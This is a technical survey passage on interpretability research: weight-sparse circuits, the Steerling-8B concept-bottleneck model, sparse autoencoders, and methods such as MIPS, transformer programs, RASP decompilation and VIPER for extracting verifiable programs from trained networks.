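The circuit closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, a rule a programmer could write in one line. In the first layer, one neuron gives a positive value at any opening quotation mark, and another gives a positive value at a double mark and a negative value at a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's value to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the string. A positive value raises the probability of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises that of a closing single mark.

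Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough, rather than counting brackets. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute the average, so they tested the whole model on long nested lists, and it did start to close them wrongly. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake. This is good evidence that reading a circuit can reveal a fault that isn't apparent from the training data. It also points to a problem with turning networks into verified code, because a faithful copy of this circuit would fail any sensible specification for closing brackets.

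Each circuit took a researcher about a day to understand, and Gao and colleagues chose these examples partly because they looked simple. Even these circuits are entangled with the rest of the network. The four main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections, but the circuit uses only nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections.

### Why a larger model helps

For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but raises the loss. Gao and colleagues found that increasing the model's total size while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduces both circuit size and loss.

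Suppose a table may have 100,000 nonzero weights. Each number has 100 connections if the table connects 1,000 numbers to 1,000 others, but only ten if it connects 10,000 to 10,000, which makes each number easier to understand. In principle, the larger table can't be worse, because any arrangement of weights in the smaller one fits into one corner of it. The same number of weights can also describe more in the larger table, because their positions carry information, and specifying a position takes about 27 bits there instead of 20.

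This is encouraging, since developers tend to build larger models anyway, but a larger table takes more computation to train. The training program calculates an adjustment for every position, including those it is about to set to zero, and the large table has a hundred times as many positions. The measurements also come from 20 tasks that a beginner in Python could do. Gao and colleagues say that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion weights. They also say that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that defy any simple description.

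### Which part of the cost would last

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think engineering could remove part of this extra compute but not all of it.

The lasting part comes from how chips work. Graphics processors are fast because they have units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, but almost every number in a block from a sparse table is zero. Other units can handle scattered numbers but are much slower. For Nvidia's H100 chip, Gao and colleagues cite about 989 trillion operations per second for the block units and about 60 trillion for everything else. So even if a sparse model needed only as many multiplications as a dense one, it would take at least 16 times as long on that chip. A chip designed for sparse models would still need wiring from every memory location to every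 arithmetic unit, which takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency.

They consider the other inefficiencies fixable, though they have not fixed most of them. Many neurons stop responding to anything during training and waste compute. The program stores running averages for every weight but needs only a tiny fraction of them, and an early attempt to store fewer made the models noticeably worse. Finding the largest values also took a lot of time until they wrote a faster search. Their arguments suggest that these models could need far less than 1,000 times the compute of a dense model, but still more than a dense model.

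Gao and colleagues therefore say these models are unlikely ever to match the capability of the best dense ones. Leo Gao, the paper's first author, writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity comes "at a terrible cost". He considers having to train a new model a drawback, but his team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

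His team proposes two other uses. It could train sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in dense models, or train a sparse model to match a dense one on a narrow subject, such as deception. In a first test of the second idea, the team trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its internal values and those of a dense model. When the researchers changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to translate the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task.

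### Do the circuits show what the model does?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had clearly smaller circuits. But he found that the pruning procedure can produce a circuit that the model doesn't use.

In one test, he invented a nonsense task. A sentence such as "when leo went to the woods," had to continue with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No model trained on stories does this. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about ten nodes. Choosing what to delete is evidently enough to create a new behaviour.

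Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him" because Leo, the first person named, is male. In every training example, the two people had opposite genders, so choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender worked equally well. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points. Many of the resulting circuits followed this wrong rule and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those cases right.

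Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. He replaced deleted values with zero, and he thinks using their average instead might have given more faithful but larger circuits. The bracket circuit is better supported than his examples, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict a mistake that the unpruned model then made. Someone who writes code from a circuit needs this kind of test, since a program can match a network on every pruning example and still use a different rule.

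Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They set one nonzero weight at a time to zero and noted where in a large body of text the predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places. They kept a function only if switching the weight back on in the places it picked out restored at least three quarters of what the model had lost, and switching it on everywhere else restored at most a quarter. They also rejected functions that covered more than half of the text.

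| Model | Weights whose description passes on one new sample of text | Weights that pass reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly makes individual weights easier to describe. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description, and the descriptions that pass explain only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Some of that 85% may have too little effect to measure. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed the strict test.

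### A readable layer in an opaque model

In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs announced what it calls the first inherently interpretable language model. The model has eight billion weights, and anyone can download it. The company put a concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues had used on x-rays and bird photos, at the end of a language model.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how they built it. They first trained a program to label more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 named concepts, such as a topic or a tone of voice. The model also finds about 100,000 further concepts by itself, which start out without names. Just before the last step, it splits its list of numbers for the current position, $h$, into three parts:

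$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

The named concepts supply $\hat{k}$, the unnamed ones supply $\hat{u}$, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The last step is a weighted sum, so a user can calculate exactly how much each concept added to the score of each possible next word.

Since $\varepsilon$ is the remainder, the three parts always add up to $h$, so splitting $h$ does not change the scores. Only training pushes the model to use the concepts, by sometimes deleting $\varepsilon$ and, in the early stages, often replacing the model's guesses about the concepts with the correct labels. Madsen and colleagues compared versions with and without $\varepsilon$, and kept it because the versions without it lost too much capability. However, Guide Labs reports that removing $\varepsilon$ from the finished model has little effect on several benchmarks, so the finished model may depend on it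 less.

The company says that the concepts supply over 84% of the contribution to each token's score. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, and it adds the sizes of contributions regardless of their sign. Suppose the named concepts add 5 points to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5, and the remainder adds 1. The concepts then account for 10 of 11 points, or 91%, although the score rose only because of the remainder.

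Everything before the split is an ordinary opaque network, which contains about 96% of the model's weights. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim people can understand the entire model. A user might learn that the concept "medical advice" raised the probability of a word, but not how the model computed that medical advice was relevant.

### How well the model performs

After the main training run of 1.2 trillion tokens, Steerling-8B scored 29.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which guessing gives 25%. It solved 14.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and 4.9% of those in HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs. Madsen and colleagues attribute these results to a training schedule that hid too much of the text and to a lack of mathematics and code in the data. A short trial with better data and a better schedule raised the MMLU score to 41.6%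 and the GSM8K score to 32.8%, but the HumanEval score only to 5.5%. The team then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens of a similar mixture.

Guide Labs reports that its model scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute, and that it beats LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B on average. Both of those models date from 2023, and training data have improved since then, so the comparison doesn't show how much the readable layer reduces performance.

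A better test is to train the same network with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues did this for two designs at a range of small sizes and conclude that the module causes "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". The module's share of the weights falls from 89% in a model with ten million weights to 4% in Steerling-8B, so this overhead nearly disappears with size. The fitted curves are less convincing evidence about quality. They imply that with unlimited training, loss would level off at 1.86 for an ordinary model and 1.19 for a model with concepts, so the readable model would end up better. Madsen and colleagues explain that the large concept module raises the loss of the smallest models, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. The uncertainty range for the 1.19 estimate is about 0.5 to 1.6, so the curves cannot rule out a modest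 permanent loss of quality. The February release did not include the training code that outsiders would need to repeat the comparison.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether users can control the model through its concepts. They added a concept's direction to the model's internal values and had a language model grade the resulting text from 0 to 2. This method scored 1.07 for presence of the concept, compared with 0.91 for asking for it in the prompt. But writing quality was lower, at 0.97 compared with 1.59 for prompting, and about a third of the less common concepts never became active at any strength. They added special training to fix this.

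A LessWrong post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't determine its output. This is wrong for the final step, where each concept's contribution is a term in the sum. The objection is stronger for the earlier steps, because the model computes its concept scores from $h$, which already holds nearly everything the model has computed about the next word. The concepts may therefore describe a prediction that the opaque network has already made.

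### Translating an ordinary model after training

Developers can also train a dense model as usual and translate its activations, the values it computes while processing a text, into readable ones afterwards. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder. It approximates the activations $h$ at one point in the network as

$$\hat{h} = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n,$$

where $b$ and the directions $d_1$ to $d_n$ are fixed, and the strengths $f_1$ to $f_n$ depend on the text. There may be millions of directions, but for any one token nearly all the strengths are zero. People can often name a direction by looking at the texts that activate it.

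To measure how much the approximation $\hat{h}$ discards, researchers feed it to the rest of the network in place of $h$ and see how far the loss rises. A rise that looks harmless can matter, because loss falls very slowly as training compute increases. In the fits by Madsen and colleagues, the loss of ordinary language models is proportional to $C^{-0.06}$, where $C$ is the training compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute therefore has a loss only about 15% higher, and a 1% higher loss is equivalent to about 15% less compute, so it makes sense to state the damage as lost training compute.

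In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million directions on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations at one point in the network with the autoencoder's approximation, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Later work mostly reports other measures. In 2025 Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark slightly adjusted the language model to suit its autoencoder, which removed 30% to 55% of the rise in loss on Google's open Gemma models. If the same held for GPT-4, then by the power law above, the 10% of compute would become 20% to 35%. This estimate is rough because the law comes from much smaller models, but it suggests that better methods can recover part of the lost performance. Replacing more of the network does more damage. Also in 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all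 the neuron layers of a small model with cross-layer transcoders, a related tool that approximates what the neurons compute. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time.

Some of the newest work tries to avoid both this loss and the extra compute that sparse training requires. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for a way to extract circuits from dense models with less compute. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a dense model's computation can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with an autoencoder's directions. If this holds up, researchers could trace circuits without replacing any activations, and so without increasing the loss.

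Readable activations also don't guarantee readable connections. According to a 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, even perfectly chosen features would have to share a limited number of channels. Two features that never occur in the same text can therefore have a strong connection that does nothing useful, and a reader may mistake it for part of the algorithm. Weight-sparse training avoids this problem by removing most connections from the start.

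A translated model can also produce the right answers by a different method. In an artificial network whose computation was known, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that transcoders can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts. For example, a model might name the capital of a city's state by first identifying the state and then looking up its capital, while the translation might go straight from city to capital. The translation would be right for every city in the test, but if someone changed which state the model assigns to a city, the translation would still give the old capital.

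## Extracting code from a trained network

The proposal to deploy verified code assumes that people or AI systems can translate what a network has learned into code. With weight-sparse circuits, a researcher who has understood a circuit still has to write the program. Several groups have automated the whole process and extracted exact programs from very small networks, but in language models they have replaced only some of the parts with code.

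### How MIPS turns a network into Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a system from Tegmark's group. MIPS trains a neural network on a task and then, without human help, writes a Python program that performs the same task.

MIPS uses a recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and keeps a few numbers as its memory. If $x_i$ is the item it reads at step $i$, $h_i$ the memory after that step and $y_i$ the output, then

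$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are small neural networks. A program is easier to extract from a smaller network, so MIPS starts with tiny ones. It trains five copies of each layout from different random weights and moves to larger layouts until one copy gets a whole test batch of 65,536 examples right. Then it searches back for the smallest layout that still manages this.

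Next, MIPS simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, doubling every number in the memory and halving the weights that read it leaves the outputs unchanged. MIPS searches these equivalent sets for one with many zeros and whole numbers, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

The third step turns the memory into discrete values. MIPS records the memory at every step of many examples and plots each recorded value as a point. If the network has learned the task cleanly, the points form tight clusters, and each cluster is one possible state of the memory. When the number of clusters is a power of two, MIPS tries to read them as combinations of bits (zeros and ones). When the clusters lie on a regular grid, it reads them as whole numbers. Suppose the memory is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps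 between them are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2, and MIPS can replace them with those whole numbers.

At this point, $f$ and $g$ are tables that map some bits or whole numbers to others. MIPS looks for a short formula that reproduces each table. For whole numbers, it tries a linear formula first and then every formula of up to six symbols. It then puts the formulas into a ready-made Python loop to complete the program.

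### Binary addition as an example

The adding network reads two ten-digit binary numbers one column at a time, starting from the right, and outputs one digit of the sum per column. Two numbers of memory are enough for this. When Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 memory states, they found four clusters, which stand for the four combinations of an output bit and a carry bit. These are also the four totals that a column can have:

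| Total of the column, including the carry from the last one | Output bit | Carry bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS starts with four unlabeled clusters, so it tries all 24 ways of assigning the four pairs of bits to them and keeps the assignment that gives the shortest program. If $b$ is the old carry and $c$ and $d$ are the two digits in the column, the program outputs 1 when an odd number of $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 1, and the new carry is 1 when $b + c + d > 1$. To add 6 (110) and 3 (011), it starts with 0 + 1, writes 1 and carries nothing. Then 1 + 1 gives 0 and a carry, 1 + 0 plus the carry gives another 0 and a carry, and the last carry gives 1, so the answer is 1001, or 9. Children learn the same method with decimal digits, and engineers have long built it into circuits as the ripple-carry adder.

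The search over assignments quickly becomes impractical as memory grows. With $b$ bits of memory there are $2^b$ clusters and $(2^b)!$ ways to label them, which is 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about $2 \times 10^{13}$ for four. At a million assignments per second, four bits would take about eight months. Many of these labellings differ only in the order of the bits or in which value counts as 1, but skipping the duplicates would still leave about 54 billion for four bits and more than $10^{31}$ for five. Almost any useful program keeps more than five bits in memory. A better way of labelling clusters might avoid this problem, and the method for whole numbers already does, since it reads their values off the grid.

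The researchers did much of the Dafny proof of the adder by hand, translating the program, writing the specification and adding the intermediate claims that Dafny needed. The published proof covers only inputs of exactly ten binary digits. There are about a million pairs of those, so a computer could have tested every one in seconds. The proof shows that extracted code can be formally verified, but a proof for numbers of any length would have better demonstrated what verification can do that testing can't.

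### What MIPS could not extract

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, such as adding up the last few numbers in a list or tracking a falling object. It solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 when asked to write the code itself, but it missed 13 of the 32 that MIPS solved, so together the two methods solved 43. These scores don't show which method is better, because GPT-4 Turbo had to guess the rule from one pair of ten-item lists, while each network trained on tens of millions of examples. They do suggest that a network can learn rules from data that a language model fails to guess.

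The success rate of about one half overstates how often extraction would work on an arbitrary task. Michaud and colleagues discarded every task that their networks had not learned perfectly. This was reasonable because they wanted to study extraction, not learning, but no network is perfect at translation or at recognizing photographs. They also wrote the task list themselves, and programmers already know algorithms for tasks like these. They think MIPS could discover new algorithms because it doesn't learn from human code. Nothing in the method rules this out, but none of the 32 extracted programs contains a new algorithm.

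Two kinds of failure account for most of the other 30 tasks. Sometimes the clusters were too blurred. In a task about differences between absolute values, the extracted table had a few errors, so no short formula fitted it, although a person could see the rule in the table. In other tasks, such as finding the most common number so far, the memory varied continuously and had no clusters. Michaud and colleagues expect to fix both problems, the second by letting the programs use decimal variables. The second problem seems harder to measure in a large network, where continuous values are normal and thousands of them interact.

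Extracted code can also be correct but hard to read. In one version of the program that adds up the last five numbers, the five variables start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and one line replaces $b$ with $b - c - d - e + x + 480$. The version produced with the simplification step stores the last five numbers and adds them.

### Training transformers that convert into programs

MIPS works on recurrent networks, while current language models are transformers. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted a transformer so heavily that they can always convert the trained network into Python. Each value inside the network is a named variable, and nearly all the variables hold one of a few categories. An attention head follows a rule such as "find the nearest earlier position where the preceding letter was the same as this one" and copies one variable from that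 position, though some heads count matches instead. The neuron layers are lookup tables, and the last step adds up weighted scores for each possible answer.

Training adjusts a network in small steps, but some choices, such as which variable an attention head reads, are discrete. Training therefore starts with a blend of all the options for each choice and gradually sharpens it until only one is left. The network is then converted into a Python program that computes exactly what the network computes, so any loss of accuracy comes before the conversion.

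Friedman and colleagues got programs that were more than 99% accurate on five of seven small tasks, including sorting and reversing a list. Accuracy was 98.4% on a sixth task and 75.7% on the seventh, ranking letters by how often they occur. The inputs were at most 8 tokens long, or 16 for matching brackets. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, and their lead grew with longer lists and larger vocabularies, to more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

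The researchers blame most of this on training. For many of the tasks they can write a perfect program of the required form by hand, but the training procedure doesn't find it. For those tasks the accuracy lost to the restriction, $C(\mathcal{S})$, is zero, and the whole gap is the restricted model's extra error, $e_{\mathcal{S}}$. Better training methods could therefore close it. On a more practical task, picking out names of people, places and organizations in news reports, the convertible transformer scored 76.1 out of 100 and the ordinary one scored 70.5. A rule that gives each word its most common label scored 66.2. The training set had only about 14,000 sentences, so the ordinary transformer was probably not close to its best either.

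### Errors that the accuracy scores hid

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 networks of this kind on nine tasks and checked them more strictly. Earlier work had counted how many individual output symbols were right. Lee and colleagues also counted how many complete answers were right, and for some tasks the best networks looked much worse:

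| Task | Symbols correct | Complete answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Matching two kinds of brackets | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

The addition task uses numbers of at most two digits. MIPS extracted a perfect adder from a network whose memory holds two numbers, so the task doesn't prevent perfect extraction. Lee and colleagues raised the addition score to 76.3% by using more balanced training examples, larger networks and different training times, but a checker still found wrong answers.

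The sharpening step can destroy a good solution. At one point in training, a network for addition that still blended its options got 90.5% of complete answers right, but the Python program extracted from it then got 14.2%. The network relied on the blends, which the program could not express. Further training didn't solve the problem, because the network's score had fallen to 56.1% by the end of the run.

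A program can get a perfect score on a test set and still contain a mistake. One program had to replace each value in a list with the number of times that value occurs. It got every test example right, but when Lee and colleagues gave it seven copies of the number 4, it answered six each time. They could see the cause in the code, which counted seven correctly but had a list of possible answers that ended at six, because no training example had needed a seven. This kind of input is easy to miss, since a random list of seven values drawn from six symbols has only a 1 in 46,656 chance of being all the same value. After the researchers added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, all five were right on every one of the 335,922 possible inputs.

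This favours code, since nobody could have read the same fault so directly off the weights of an ordinary transformer. But only a small part was readable. The programs for ranking values by frequency have over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could explain particular mistakes in them but could not work out the whole algorithm. Checking the programs is also slow. For one counting task, a solver (a program that searches for inputs that break a stated rule) took about 100 minutes to cover inputs of seven tokens. It had not finished eight tokens after eight hours, so the researchers ran the extracted program on every eight-token input instead. Other researchers are working on better designs, such as the Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code* (2026).

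### Decompiling ordinary transformers

A convertible transformer has to be trained from scratch, so it doesn't help with existing networks. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from ordinary small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They first rewrite the entire transformer in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations match what attention heads and neuron layers do. The rewritten program has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. It matches the transformer exactly if the step that rescales values between layers can be replaced by a linear one.

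A transformer with four layers of four heads each, trained to find the most common character in a string, first became a program of 16,201,616 lines, far too long to read. Huang and colleagues then deleted whatever had little effect on the answers and replaced tables of learned numbers with simple operations where they could, which left three lines. The shortened program calculates what share of the string each character makes up and picks the character with the highest share. The program extracted from a much smaller transformer trained on the same task also shrank to three lines, from 56.

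They count an extraction as successful if the program gives the same answer as the network, at every position, on at least 90% of test inputs. The results depended on whether the network had learned a rule that also worked on longer inputs than it had trained on:

| Type of task | Network handles longer inputs | Successful extractions |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms such as sorting and copying | Yes | 8 of 8 |
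| Algorithms such as sorting and copying | No | 0 of 3 |
| Artificial languages such as nested brackets | Yes | 9 of 14 |
| Artificial languages such as nested brackets | No | 0 of 3 |

This is good evidence that networks which generalize well often contain short programs. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks, not their method, because a network that has learned a patchwork of special cases has no short program to extract. They may be right, but a company that wants to replace its network with code has the same problem either way. The 90% threshold is also low for a replacement. Some disagreements may be cases where the program corrects the network's mistakes and others may be new errors, but the match rate doesn't show which.

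The researchers don't expect to turn an entire language model into a simple RASP program, because the text it learns from is too varied. They think such models may contain short programs for particular jobs. One candidate is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed. Their method recovered this mechanism from a small transformer that copies strings, and other researchers have found it in real language models.

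### Programs in place of attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried to replace only one component of real language models. For every token, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can draw on, then copies information from them in those proportions. The grid of these weights is the head's attention pattern. Hayes and colleagues showed a language model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, each head's strongest weights on sentences from children's stories and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. The model could revise each function once, after being shown where the function did best and worst.

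They produced 1,664 programs this way, one for each head in four models, for about $150, or nine cents a head. To score a program, they compare its predicted grid $\hat{A}$ with the real one $A$, cell by cell:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum \min(A, \hat{A})}{\sum \max(A, \hat{A})}.$$

If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on the previous token and 0.2 on the first token, and the program puts everything on the previous token, the program has placed 80% of the weight correctly. The overlap is 67%, because it is the sum of the smaller values (0.8) divided by the sum of the larger ones (1.2). The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2 (a small OpenAI model from 2019), 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% for Meta's Llama-3B. By the same arithmetic, 79% means that about 88% of the weight is in the right place. The programs matched BERT, an older model whose heads can also draw on later tokens,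 much less well.

For these averages, Hayes and colleagues matched each head with the best-fitting program from the whole collection, not necessarily the one the language model wrote for it. In TinyLlama, 99.9% of heads did better with a program written for some other head. So the programs are more like a set of common patterns than explanations of individual heads.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the heads that matched best. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so it rises when the model predicts the next token less well. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%, which adds about 0.15 to the loss. For a model with a loss of 2, that is a 7% increase. A rough estimate from the power law that Madsen and colleagues fitted to small models suggests that this is equivalent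 to losing about 70% of the training compute.

Most of the model stays neural, because a program supplies only the attention pattern, which determines where a head copies from. Learned weights still determine what the head copies and what the rest of the model does with it. In GPT-2, about 14 million of the 124 million weights compute attention patterns, so replacing a quarter of the heads removes about 3% of the weights. A proof about one of these programs would establish which tokens a head attends to, but almost nothing about the text the model writes.

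There is also doubt about how much the replaced heads contributed. For comparison, Hayes and colleagues deleted the same heads instead of replacing them. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did. In TinyLlama, deleting the first quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them. On multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, replacing 30% to 40% of the heads made little difference in any of the models, but deletion did just as well until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Each test had only 200 questions, so a drop of three or four points could easily be chance. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their programs almost completely capture what up to 30% to 40% of heads do. The deletion results support a weaker conclusion, that many of these heads can be removed without a detectable drop in test scores.

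### Does a smarter network give up more of its knowledge?

So far, extraction has worked only on small networks or small parts of larger ones. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems can extract a larger share of their own knowledge. Cats can't write down anything they know, people can put a modest fraction of their knowledge into Python, and he expects a network close to superintelligence to be very good at it. If he is right, extraction would become easier just as networks became dangerous. But cats and people are only two data points, and people can write down what they know partly because they have language and thousands of years of accumulated notation.

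The rise in overlap from 69% to 74% to 79% seems to support the conjecture. Hayes and colleagues suggest that larger models have more heads, so each head can specialize in a narrower job that is easier to describe. But the rise could also come from heads that do very little. Many heads put nearly all their weight on the first token, whatever the text, and a one-line program reproduces that. If larger models have more such heads, the average overlap rises without anyone extracting more knowledge. The deletion results for TinyLlama fit this explanation.

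The trend is also weak evidence, because it covers only three models and the reported figures don't agree. Each head was matched to the best of the programs written for its own model, so a TinyLlama head had 704 candidates and a GPT-2 head only 144. The number of candidates can't explain the further rise from TinyLlama to Llama-3B, though, since Llama-3B has slightly fewer heads and so fewer programs. When each head was paired with the program written for it, the average overlap fell from 46% in GPT-2 to 28% in TinyLlama, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. The appendix also gives averages of 61% and 67% for the best programs in these two models, lower than the main text, and describes the matches in Llama-3B as generally moderate compared with those in GPT-2.

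The decompiled transformers are better evidence for Tegmark's conjecture. Researchers could extract a short program from the networks that had learned a general rule, but nothing from the others. If more capable networks rely more on general rules, more of what they do should be extractable. However, a more capable language model also stores more facts and exceptions, which have no short description. The conjecture depends on the balance between general rules and these facts and exceptions, and experiments on single-task networks with a few layers can't settle it.

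None of these studies tests what Tegmark actually predicts, which is that the network does the exporting. In all of them, an outside procedure or another language model did the work. A proper test would take a series of networks of increasing ability and ask each to write programs that do what it can do, with the same budget and with no neural parts left in the result. For each task one could then calculate

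$$\text{extracted fraction} = \frac{\text{program's score} - \text{score from guessing}}{\text{network's score} - \text{score from guessing}}.$$

On a fixed list of easy tasks, the fraction would rise automatically, because every network soon reaches 100% and the programs catch up. The list would have to include tasks that each network can do and its predecessor could not, as well as tasks such as translation for which nobody has written good code. The researchers would also need to test programs written without access to the network, to find out how much of the extracted programs' performance came from the network's weights and how much from standard programming knowledge.

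Extracted code can fall further behind networks even if the extracted fraction rises. Suppose a network scores 90% on a test where guessing scores 50%, and its program scores 70%. The program has captured 20/40, or 50%, of the network's gain over guessing. If a later network scores 98% and its program 76%, the fraction rises to 26/48, or 54%, but the gap between them grows from 20 points to 22.

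## Programs in place of agents

Most of the networks discussed so far make one prediction at a time, but an agent acts over many steps, and each action changes the situation it faces next. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy. In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns a policy by trial and error, with training making the actions that led to more reward more likely. Programs have replaced these networks most successfully on narrow control problems, such as playing Pong or balancing a pole.

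### Decision trees that copy a network

A decision tree fitted only to a record of a neural policy's games copies the policy badly, because the tree's first small mistake leads to a position that the network never reached, so the record has no move for it. VIPER, the method in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), builds on an earlier solution to this problem. The tree plays the game itself, and the network then labels every position the tree reached with the move the network would have made. VIPER fits a new tree to all the positions collected so far and repeats the process, 80 times in the case of Pong.

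VIPER also concentrates on the positions where a mistake costs most. Many neural policies come with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. If $a^*$ is the network's own choice, VIPER samples each situation in proportion to

$$Q(s,a^*) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the loss from making the worst possible move. While the ball is flying away from the paddle, this is close to zero, and just before the ball passes the paddle it is large. With this weighting, a tree with 769 nodes played perfect Pong. Without it, a perfect tree needed 7,967.

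| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong, one player against a wall | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Making a simulated two-legged robot run | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The scores on the first three tasks are the highest possible, and the tree for the robot lost about 4%. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can list the rules behind any one action of a large VIPER tree but can't carry out its computation themselves. The criticism is fair if the trees are meant as explanations, but Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could verify.

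Bastani and colleagues verified a decision tree that plays simplified Pong. The ball moves in straight lines and the tree consists of if-statements, so a solver can check every possible game at once. The solver has to show that any ball starting in the top half of the screen is on its way back up within 40 steps, which means that the player never loses, however long the game lasts. The first tree had a perfect average score over 50 test games, but the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one node to the tree, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that it never loses. The original network didn't make this mistake, but they had no way of knowing whether it made others.

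They could not prove the same for Atari Pong, because they had no exact description of how that game moves the ball. They could only prove that small changes in the inputs would not change the tree's move. A guarantee about what happens in the world requires a model of the world as well as a readable policy. The Atari tree also received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle from other software, not the screen image, so its inputs were meaningful columns, like those of the models that do well on tables.

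### Short programs that drive a car

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for short programs instead of trees. A person first writes a sketch, a grammar that limits the program's form. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed programs that switch between several PID controllers, which are standard engineering formulas that correct an error according to its present size, recent total and rate of change. The search then finds the switching conditions and the numbers in each formula. It looks for programs that act like a trained neural driver, and regularly adds situations its best program has encountered to those used for the comparison.

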